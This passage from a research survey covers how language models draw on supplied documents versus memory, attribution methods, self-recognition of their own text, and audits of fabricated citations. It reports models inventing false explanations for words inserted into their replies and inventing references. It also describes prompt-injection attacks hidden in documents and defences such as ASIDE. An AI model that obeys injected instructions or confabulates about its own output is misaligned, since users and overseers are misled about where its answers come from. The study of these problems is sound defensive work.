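An exact passage can also mislead if the software cuts it too short. A sentence reporting one side's argument in a lawsuit may look like the court's decision if the text around it is missing. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of AI-Q's extracts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's had lost important context. MS-Agent's reports also sometimes cited the identifiers of its own notes instead of those of the original documents. A pointer system therefore has to check that each identifier leads to an original document, and let the reader open the surrounding text.

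### Long documents and long conversations

Longer documents can increase fabrication even when they include the right information. In Roig's test, the lowest fabrication rate of any model nearly tripled when the documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested fabricated answers to more than 10% of the questions about missing information. The other 24 models weren't tested at that length, so part of the increase in the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens could come from the change in models.

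Making a model always pick the most probable token does not reliably reduce fabrication. This setting gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, but most models fabricated less when token selection was more random.

More searching can have a similar effect. Onweller and colleagues repeated their test on two models with different limits on tool calls, such as searches. The share of claims supported by their sources fell as the limit rose:

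| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages at every limit, so the decline came from how the models used the pages they found. Onweller and colleagues do not report how many claims these percentages are based on, and individual changes, such as GPT-5.4's final drop, may be partly noise. Reports based on more searches may also attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Even so, asking an agent to search more widely may not make its citations more reliable.

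Long conversations add another source of error, because the model's earlier answers become part of its context. Fan and colleagues found that hallucinations increased in later turns and attributed this to earlier mistakes carrying over. Hirsch and colleagues saw mistakes carry over in the same way between the parts of a research agent. In one case, the model that summarised search results invented a claim, and the models that took notes and wrote the report repeated it. An instruction to use only cited material would not have prevented this if the invented claim already had a citation.

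## Can an observer tell whether an answer came from a document or from memory?

An observer can read a document to see whether it supports an answer, and can delete the document and rerun the model to see whether the answer depends on it. But if the model has also memorized the fact, neither test shows which source it used. Researchers have also looked for signs of the source inside the network. A method from May 2026 seemed promising, but a follow-up in October suggests that it mostly detected differences in wording between older and newer texts.

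### Support and cause

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and supplies a passage that names Paris. The passage supports the answer "Paris", but the model could have given that answer without it. Support and cause can come apart in both directions:

| | The document helped cause the answer | The document had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The document supports the answer | The model read the fact | The model recalled a fact that is also in the document |
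| The document does not support the answer | The model misread the document | The model recalled or invented something else |

Citation checks, including those behind the rates of unsupported claims in the previous section, check only whether a source supports a claim, not whether the model used that source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that if a model misreads a sentence, a search for text that supports its claim may find nothing. A search for the text that led to the claim would find the misread sentence, which shows what went wrong.

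The cause of an answer also matters when facts change. A model that recalls a company's refund policy from memory will answer incorrectly once the policy changes, even if the new version is in its context. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives another reason to identify the cause. When a user suggests an answer, the model's agreement is independent evidence only if the model would have given that answer anyway.

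An observer can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from a document or from the model's memory. One model might copy "Paris" from a passage, while another ignores the passage and recalls the fact. The question, passage and answer are identical in both cases, so any test that uses only these must give the same result for both models. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. An observer therefore has to change the input or look inside the model. If the model reports its source, that report is also output, and whether it is reliable is a separate question.

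### Deleting parts of the context

ContextCite estimates how much each sentence in the context influenced an answer:

1. It splits the context into sentences.
2. It deletes a random selection, giving each sentence an even chance of staying.
3. It computes the probability that the model would now give its original answer.
4. It repeats this with other random selections, at least 32 times in the published tests.
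5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain.

The formula is:

logit(*p*) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *v*₁ is 1 if the first sentence stays and 0 if it is missing, and *w*₁ is that sentence's influence score. The logit is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), a rescaled probability rather than the raw token score described earlier. A logit is easier to predict with a sum because it can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

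An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method sets most scores to zero, which lets it work with few deletions. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite used 32 deletions for a context of 98 sentences and found two sentences that mattered.

In the following hypothetical example, one sentence names the capital of France and another names the new director of a small company:

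| Answer | Probability without the sentence | Probability with it | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| The company's new director | 0.02 | 0.95 | 6.84 |

The model almost never names the director without the sentence, so the sentence must have caused that answer. It would probably have named Paris anyway, so the small change shows only that it didn't need the sentence for that answer. It may still have copied "Paris" from the passage, and would have used its memory only if the passage had been missing.

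An answer can also stay probable after a deletion because the rest of the context supports it. Suppose two sentences name the director, and the answer's probability is 0.95 with either or both but 0.02 with neither. Deleting them one at a time changes nothing, so both would score zero. Deleting random sets of sentences sometimes removes both, and a simple linear fit would give each a score of 3.42 in log-odds, half the full effect. To test what the model knows on its own, an observer has to delete every passage that contains the fact.

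Deletion works well when the context contains something the model could not have learned in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make a model give an attacker's chosen answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time.

It can also help check whether the context supports an answer. Llama 3 8B judged the accuracy of its own answers much better when it saw only the sentences that had most influenced them than when it saw the whole context.

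### When the model already knows the fact

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how these scores change when a model learns the facts in advance. They fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with six passages, three from that collection and three from texts left out of the fine-tuning. They compared the scores from four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning.

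Three of the methods, including ContextCite, tended to give lower scores after fine-tuning. They also ranked the passages differently, with agreement between the two rankings ranging from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means the same order. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model's weights already contain its information. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to deletion itself, because removing a sentence from the context doesn't remove the fact from the weights.

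They also tried to use the scores to tell passages in the fine-tuning collection apart from new ones. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the scores don't reveal what was in the training data. But a model can still read a passage it has seen before, and the labels record only where each passage came from, not whether the model used it. The test therefore can't show how often the scores identify the source of an answer.

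### Cheaper ways to estimate influence

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 more times for every answer, so researchers have looked for methods that need less computation. One option is to use the weights that the model's attention heads give to earlier tokens as it writes. Averaging these weights over all the heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

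Some attention heads are much more informative than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows this with a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football match. One head gave high weights to the three field goal distances in the report, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated text. The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of deletions.

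Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from many deletions. But since AT2 is trained to predict the effects of deletion, it probably also gives low scores to passages whose content the model could supply from memory.

Deletion and attention have not been compared on every kind of task, and neither always performs better. In *Tokengeist* (2026), which covers conversations with AI agents, ContextCite, a deletion method, beat attention for two of four models on one benchmark.

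Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, delete one sentence of the context at a time. For each token of the answer, they compare the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just the one that appears in the answer, with and without the sentence. They measure the difference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and at most ln 2. They add up the divergences across the answer and consider the sentence with the highest total the most influential.

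This method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the alternatives tested, including ContextCite. It needs a run for every sentence, so ContextCite with 32 deletions takes less compute for longer documents. Accuracy here means choosing a sentence that the dataset marks as containing the evidence, which is closer to testing whether the sentence supports the answer than whether it caused the answer. If the model had recalled the answer from memory, the method should choose no sentence, but this test would count that as a mistake.

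*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) looks for a way to estimate the effect of deleting each sentence with guaranteed accuracy and fewer runs. Faster estimates would make such tests more practical, but the tests would still measure only what happens when the text is missing.

### Making the document and memory disagree

Changing a document can be more informative than deleting it. If the passage names Rome as the capital of France, the answer shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory. Yu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 113 questions, after checking what the model answered without a passage:

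| Passage | Answer from memory | Answer from the altered passage | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Contradicts memory | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Contradicts memory, in other words | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Contradicts memory, words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Contains both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |
| Is about something else | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |

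Paraphrasing the passage made little difference, but shuffling its words halved the share of answers that followed it. The model therefore responded to the passage's meaning as well as to the presence of a different name. When the passage contained both answers, the model usually gave the one it had memorized.

These percentages depend on the questions asked. On another set, the same model followed the contradicting passage 94.2% of the time. How often a model follows the document also varies with the model's certainty about the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines cases where the prompt leads the model to draw on both the document and its own knowledge. A Llama model followed the document 84.6% of the time when it was least certain of the fact, but only 53.8% when it was most certain. The other four models showed the same pattern.

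Someone who runs a document-based assistant could use this method by changing a fact in a test copy of a document and checking whether the answers change too. This would show whether the assistant will follow an update, but not where its original answer came from. A model that answers "Rome" when the passage is changed to say Rome may still have recalled "Paris" from memory when the passage said Paris.

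Deletion is also more useful when the passage and the model's memory conflict. In the same experiment, ContextCite's scores predicted with an AUROC of 0.868 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) whether Llama would follow the passage or its memory.

### Components that copy and components that recall

Researchers also use conflicts between context and memory to look for the parts of a model that favour each source. Some attention heads promote the answer in the context, and others the answer from memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier experiments that traced conflicts over capital cities to specific heads. It also describes experiments in which researchers switched off selected heads to make a model rely more on one source. Another team trained models to choose between context and memory, and found a single direction in one layer's activations that controlled which source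 the model relied on.

Largely separate groups of attention heads seem to carry information from the passage and information from the model's memory, and both kinds can be present at once, according to earlier work that Brink and colleagues summarise in a paper discussed below. If so, an answer may not have a single source, because the passage and the model's memory could both make "Paris" more likely.

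*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites experiments in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Changing one head may therefore not steer a model reliably, and an active context head is not enough to show that an answer came from the context.

The newest causal evidence comes from Yu and colleagues (October 2026), who compared a model's activations for passages that agreed and disagreed with its memory, and found the main direction in which the activations differed. They then shifted the activations along this direction without changing the prompt. This switched 24 of 110 Llama answers and 20 of 100 Qwen answers from memory to the passage. Random changes of the same size switched none of the Llama answers. Only changes to the middle and late layers had a clear effect.

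However, some of the detailed numbers look odd. In one set of results, the effects in the middle layers rise in exact steps of 0.005 in all three models. In another, the margins of error are almost the same for 87 questions as for 777, although a larger sample should normally give a smaller margin. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Even if the results hold, they show only that researchers can change which source a model uses when the two conflict. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which source an answer came from when both agree.

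### Reading the source from activations

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell reading from recall without using conflicts between document and memory. They first tested whether three small open models could supply names from Wikipedia passages without seeing the passages. They then removed the names a model knew, so that it had to recall them, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to read them.

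The best probe's F1 score, averaged over the two categories (macro-F1), was 0.96. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so wording explains only part of the probe's success.

In the training examples, however, the passage contained the answer whenever the model had to read it and lacked the answer whenever the model had to recall it. A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the answer is present rather than whether the model used it. When the researchers put the right answer into an unrelated passage, their simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing.

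The hardest case is again when the model knows the answer and the passage also contains it. The probe classified 87.1% of these answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly rely on the context here, but nobody knows the true source of these answers. A probe that only detected whether the answer appeared in the passage would also classify most of them this way.

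#### Testing for training data instead

Yu and colleagues took a less direct approach in the May 2026 version of *The Attribution Blind Spot*. A model may already store the contents of a document it was trained on, so reading that document might affect it differently than reading a new one. They gave 250 Wikipedia passages to nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and compared each model's activations with and without each passage. They then trained a classifier to predict from the differences whether a passage had been in the training data.

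The new method's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model. Likelihood-based measures, which use how predictable the text is to the model, scored only 0.55 to 0.60. On another collection of texts, the new method did no better than guessing, with scores from 0.48 to 0.55.

Even a perfect score would not have shown where an answer came from. A model can take an answer from a document it is given even if that document was in its training data. It can also recall the answer from memory when the document is new, if the same fact appeared elsewhere in training. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not certify which source the model used for any single answer.

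The labels were also uncertain. Yu and colleagues assumed that the training data included passages from before March 2017 but not those from after February 2018. But the nine models date from 2024, so their training data probably included many of the later passages too.

The October paper casts doubt on whether the method detects training data. A classifier that used only the words in the same 250 passages, without any language model, had an AUROC of 0.965. This was higher than all nine scores in the May paper's main test, although some variants of the method scored slightly above 0.965. Texts from different years mention different people and events, and the activations may have reflected only those differences.

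Yu and colleagues then used five small Pythia models to compare passages the models had already seen with passages that came later in the same training data. They could do this because Pythia's developers published the exact order of the data. The AUROC was between 0.505 and 0.510, no better than guessing. It was 0.508 for a larger model, OLMo 2 7B, but that test was too small to rule out a weak signal.

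Likelihood measures also failed on the Pythia models, so these models may have memorised little of the passages they were trained on. A larger model trained repeatedly on a document might show a clearer trace. The May results are not good evidence that the method can recognise training data, and they are even weaker evidence of whether a particular answer came from a document or from memory.

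## Can a model tell what it was given from what it wrote?

A model can sometimes tell what it was given from what it wrote, but not reliably. In one experiment, six open models always recognised a word they had just produced as their own, but after a series of other word pairs, most could hardly tell their own words from supplied ones. When a model reports whether an answer came from a document or from its own knowledge, the report depends on information stored while it was answering, so it is more than a guess made afterwards. The experiments that show this did not measure how often such reports are right in ordinary use.

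### Own words and supplied words

Psychologists use the term *reality monitoring* for the ability to tell whether a memory comes from something perceived or something imagined. A person who remembers locking the door may only have thought about doing so. According to Johnson and Raye, memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sights, sounds and setting, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People use these differences to judge where a memory came from, but they make systematic mistakes. In tests with word pairs, they often think they saw a word they only imagined.

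*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) gave a similar test to Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and four versions of Google's Gemma 3. In half the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to think of a second. In both cases, it then had to say whether the second word was "external" or "internal".

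Like people, models have to attribute a word to a source and can be confidently wrong, but they have different evidence to use. A supplied word comes with no sights or sounds for a model, only with labels in the same token sequence that mark whose turn it was. A person tested later has to rely on memory, but a model can still draw on the whole conversation as long as it fits in the context, so its mistakes are not forgetting in the usual sense.

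#### Asking immediately

When the question came right after the word, all six models correctly identified all of their own words. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from 47.9% to 100%, depending on the model and the format. Gemma 3 12B, at the low end, labeled about half of the supplied words as its own, so its perfect score on its own words partly reflects a tendency to give that answer.

Many of the errors began when the model misread the supplied word and wrote a different one. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63.2% of trials when it had to complete the whole task in one reply. A model that calls this different word its own is arguably correct, because it produced the word. In the 53 trials where Gemma copied the supplied word correctly, it always named the right source.

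Splitting the task into separate turns reduced this model's misreadings to 10.4%, but it then named the right source for only 53.5% of the words it had copied correctly.

#### Asking after a delay

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about sources. In some conversations they also received feedback on each response. Average accuracy was:

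| | Own words | Supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models answered "external" for 76.3% of supplied words and 61.5% of their own, so the 76.3% mostly reflects a habit of answering "external" rather than good memory for supplied words. In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to an external source. People tend to err in the same direction.

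A score called d′ separates this habit from a real ability to tell the sources apart. It is zero if a model answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word. Most models scored close to zero without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and scored 2.01 after 10 word pairs and 1.62 after 20. A model with no preference for either answer would need to be right about 84% and 79% of the time to get these scores.

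Misreading explains little of this. Without feedback, the models named the right source for 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly and for 67.9% of those they had misread.

Feedback removed the average preference for "external" but did not make the models more accurate overall, and its effects varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B got slightly better at telling the sources apart after 10 word pairs, but then tended to state higher confidence when it was wrong. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it tended to reverse the two sources. It could hardly have been wrong so consistently without some information about which was which.

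Feedback also multiplied the odds of misreading by 3.7. The feedback came at the start of the message containing the next word pair, which may have made the new word harder to copy.

Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default setting. If the longest conversations exceeded it, the earliest word pairs would have dropped out and the models could only have guessed. The test also used single words and open models from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may do better with whole documents. If they make the same mistake, a model could invent a page number in its third answer and present it in its tenth as something the user had supplied.

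### What determines a source report

Users often care more about whether an answer came from the attached document than about who wrote a particular word. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied what determines a model's reply when a user asks this. The model could reread the document to check whether it contains the answer, judge whether the answer fits what it knows, or use information left over from when it produced the answer.

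To separate these possibilities, the researchers edited the model's *key-value cache*. When a model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much later tokens draw on this one, and the value contains the information they take from it. The cache stores both so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Both also depend on the text before the token, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different entries in the cache after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow.

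Each trial had three steps:

1. The model read a one-sentence document and a question, and gave its answer.
2. The researchers changed part of the cache without changing the words of the question or the answer.
3. They asked for the source of the answer, and the model replied "context" for the document or "knowledge" for its own knowledge.

They started with 155 candidate facts, including capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books. The four models, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen3, had 7 to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the prompt told them to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Without any edits, the expected results were:

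| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

#### Changing the document

After a model had read, for example, that the capital is Tokyo and had answered "Tokyo", the researchers deleted the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence. All four models still reported "context" every time. They could quote the new sentence when asked, so the replacement had worked.

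The reverse edit had no effect either. When a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, inserting a document that named Paris never changed the report to "context". So the models did not base their reports on whether the current document contained the answer.

#### Transplanting the question and answer

The researchers next took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". The document named Paris in one run and was about snow in the other. They copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run to the other, whose document they left unchanged.

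The model's report matched the transplanted entries in 100% of cases, in both directions and in all four models. After a transplant, the report was "context" even for a model whose only document was about snow. Transplants between runs with the same kind of document never changed the report. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, the report matched the transplanted entries in 97.2% to 100% of cases.

The answer was the same word before and after, so the models can't have based their reports only on whether that word fitted their knowledge. The reports must depend on information stored while the models processed the question and wrote the answer.

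In the two smaller models, the researchers calculated the average difference between the cached values of runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting enough of this difference reversed at least 98.9% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

When the researchers made the same change while the model was answering, it also affected the answers. Depending on the model and the direction, it switched 51% to 85% of answers from the document's version to the model's own or the reverse, even though the prompt told the model to do the opposite. The stored information is therefore connected to how a model chooses its source. The effect on answers was weaker than the effect on reports, and in one case random changes also switched 24% of answers.

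#### Why this does not show that the reports are accurate

Afendulev and colleagues kept only *eligible* runs, in which both the answer and the unedited report matched the table of expected results. This makes the experiment easier to interpret, because every edit starts from a known answer and a known report, but it also removes runs where the model gave an unexpected report. The 100% is the share of eligible reports that changed with the transplant, not the share of all reports that were correct.

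Between 92% and 100% of runs passed the filter, depending on the model and the kind of document. The exception was the smallest OLMo model, which passed only 81% to 82% of the time with irrelevant documents, mostly because it refused to answer. These pass rates are good evidence that the reports are usually right when the document says Tokyo, since a model that answers "Tokyo" must have used the document. But anyone who can see the document and the answer could work that out without asking the model.

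A model's report of where its answer came from would be most useful when a document gives the answer as Paris and the model would have answered Paris without it. The model is then expected to report "context", but nobody can check that report, because outside tests of the document's influence fail in this case. The information stored in the model may record only that a relevant document was available.

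One result fits this interpretation. In three of the four models, transplanting only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports, while transplanting only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. This suggests that much of the relevant information was present before the model wrote its answer. It doesn't settle the matter, because the question's entries include the last tokens before the answer, where the model may already have chosen its source.

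The experiments also used only one wording of the source question and very short conversations. Source reports might be much less reliable after delays as long as those in Ranjan and colleagues' test.

### Recognising their own writing

A model could also identify its own text by its style, without any stored information about having written it. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether models can do this.

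*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had almost no ability to recognize their own writing. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When they had to pick the author from all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing.

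The models' guesses depended heavily on reputation. For the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves as the author. GPT-5 once ruled itself out by reasoning that "gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real."

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, show that how well models recognise their own text depends on how the test is set up. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. The models generally did better when comparing two texts than when judging one. They also did better when the texts appeared inside the user's message than when they appeared as the model's own earlier turns, so labelling a text as the model's own did not make it easier to recognise.

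The models also tended to identify the better text as their own. They scored almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. A test that uses much weaker models for comparison can therefore overstate how well a model recognizes its own text.

Quality doesn't fully explain the results. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each model would do against an equally strong competitor. When the models compared two texts in a user's message, the estimates for 21 of 23 model configurations were above chance, 17 of them clearly. When the models judged a single text presented as their own turn, all the estimates were within five percentage points of chance. This second task is closer to what a chatbot would need to do to decide whether it wrote an earlier message.

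#### A signal in the predictions

Models also respond differently to their own text, and this can be measured without asking them about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is low when a model assigns most of the probability to a few next tokens and high when it spreads the probability over many. They gave five chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B, their own and each other's answers. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's.

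The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. In OLMo 3 32B, the difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After preference optimisation, the model also had lower entropy for its own text when that text was in the user's turn or had no labels. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

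A model can predict its own word choices more easily, and unsurprising text makes its next predictions more certain, which seems to explain part of the low entropy. Text by another author with a very similar style could have the same effect, so low entropy does not prove that the model has identified the author.

### Words inserted into a model's reply

A *prefill* is text that software inserts as the beginning of a model's reply, which the model then continues. A model that can distinguish its own words from supplied ones should be able to detect a prefill. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first published by Anthropic in 2025, that tested whether Claude models detect prefills by checking them against what they had been about to generate.

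Lindsey asked each model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the reply. When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey first added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 often said it had meant to say the word.

Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect, nor did adding the pattern for a different word. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its activations before the reply. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind, so a report that depends on real internal information can still include a made-up explanation.

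In a related test, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word while a model read a sentence. At the best settings, all the Claude models tested did much better than chance at both naming a word related to the pattern and copying the sentence exactly, so they could keep at least some internal content separate from the text. They were worse at detecting that someone had added a pattern, and the best models did so only about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable.

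G. and Lindsey obtained a similar result by editing the cache of Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to "think of a food" and explain its interest, but began the answer with "Haggis is". The model reported that its answer had been prefilled. They then replaced the cache entries for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis, and the model almost never reported a prefill. They tested five topics, chosen because the model reliably detected the inserted text in them. The replacement had this effect for four topics, and for the fifth the probability of such a report fell to 0.16.

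The opposite edit could make the model deny writing an answer it had written. The model's report depended on stored information from the user's question, as in Afendulev and colleagues' experiments, and not on the internal representation of surprise that helps determine entropy. A model can therefore respond differently to its own text without being able to report that it wrote that text.

#### When nobody asks

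Models very rarely mention inserted words unprompted. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the model was writing. Across 19 open models, fewer than 0.1% of the judged replies stated that a word had been substituted.

Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place. The explanations given were usually wrong, which makes them confabulations about the model's own output. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful", one Qwen model wrote an apology for a slip, and another attributed the word to a typo in the user's question.

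The substitutions made the text after them harder to predict for all 19 models. Cetoli interprets this as a sign that the models register the change internally, but a strange word would make the text after it harder to predict no matter who wrote it. The test was also unusually difficult because the software kept replacing "the" when a model tried to explain what was wrong.

Asking models directly whether their reasoning was altered helps only a little. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the written reasoning of four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and warned the models that this might have happened. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which reasoning had been altered. On two of the three question sets, most results were not clearly above chance even when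 the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning.

The models detected changes in other models' reasoning about as well as changes in their own, so they seemed to be looking for oddities rather than using special knowledge of their own text. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They almost never found a missing or paraphrased step.

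Models therefore seem to detect inserted text mainly when it clashes with what came before, as "bread" and "haggis" did. A plausible false reference placed in a model's earlier reply would probably be much harder to detect. A reference the model invented itself might be even harder, because it would match both the model's style and its earlier activations.

### Marking the source inside the network

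Developers could attach the source to each token instead of relying on the model's judgement. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by style and not by label, so ordinary labels are not enough. This reliance on style also creates a security problem called prompt injection, in which a model obeys text in a document because it looks like an instruction.

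*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) explains why other common signals also can't reliably show who supplied a piece of text. The model receives each token's position, but this shows only where the token is. Text markers fail because an attacker can copy them into a document. The paper argues that reliable separation needs a source tag that users can't write and later processing can't change.

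Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built a partial version of this. A model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally, a word has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or a document. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged but rotates those of documents and other data. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

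(*x*, *y*) → (−*y*, *x*)

For example, a 90-degree rotation turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The rotation keeps all the information and adds no parameters to train. The surrounding software determines which tokens to rotate, so copying a marker into a document can't disguise its text as an instruction.

Zverev and colleagues trained several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. They tested the models by placing an unrelated command either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models using text markers and an explanatory prompt. In most cases, the models remained about as useful. An earlier design, ISE, which adds a learned set of numbers to the embeddings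 of data, did not consistently improve on text markers.

ASIDE gives only partial protection against attacks hidden in data. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks, but only from 45% to 36% on another. ASIDE marks the tokens once, at the start, and nothing forces the later layers to preserve the distinction.

ASIDE also separates instructions from data, but it does not separate documents from the model's own output. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could mark more than two categories, but they did not test this. A separate mark for the model's own tokens might prevent the mistakes in Ranjan and colleagues' test, because it would distinguish words the model had produced from words it had received. The mark would not show whether the model had read a fact in the document or recalled it.

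## How well do checks catch fabrications after they are written?

Automatic checks can catch most fabricated references, but the checks that catch the most usually also flag many real references. In a test of five checking tools, the tool that missed the fewest problematic references flagged about half of the real ones. A person therefore still has to review the flagged references, and many fabrications reach publication anyway.

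There are five main ways to check a reference:

- Index lookup searches databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title, authors and identifier.
- A second model searches the web for the work and judges whether it exists.
- Repetition means asking the same model the same question several times and keeping only the references that recur.
- Agreement means asking several models and keeping only the references that more than one of them supplies.
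- Self-verification means asking the model that wrote the answer about each of its claims in a new conversation.

Index lookup and web search compare a reference with outside records. Repetition, agreement and self-verification rely on what models learned in training, so they need no database, but they can't confirm that a work exists.

### An audit of ten commercial models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Naser left out the largest and most expensive models. The ten tested had no access to search and produced 69,557 references.

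Software compared each reference with records in three indexes and gave it a score from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each. In the main results, a reference counted as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise.

This threshold turns out to be too strict. Naser had GPT-4.1 mini, with web search, check 75 references from each of three groups. It judged all 75 of the references that scored 80 or more to be real, and also 71 of the 75 that scored between 65 and 79. Among the lowest-scoring references, it judged 8 of 75 to be real. Most of the references that the audit calls hallucinated are in the middle group, so they are probably real papers with some wrong details. A threshold of 65 gives much lower rates:

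| Model | References | Hallucinated, threshold of 80 | Hallucinated, threshold of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
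| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
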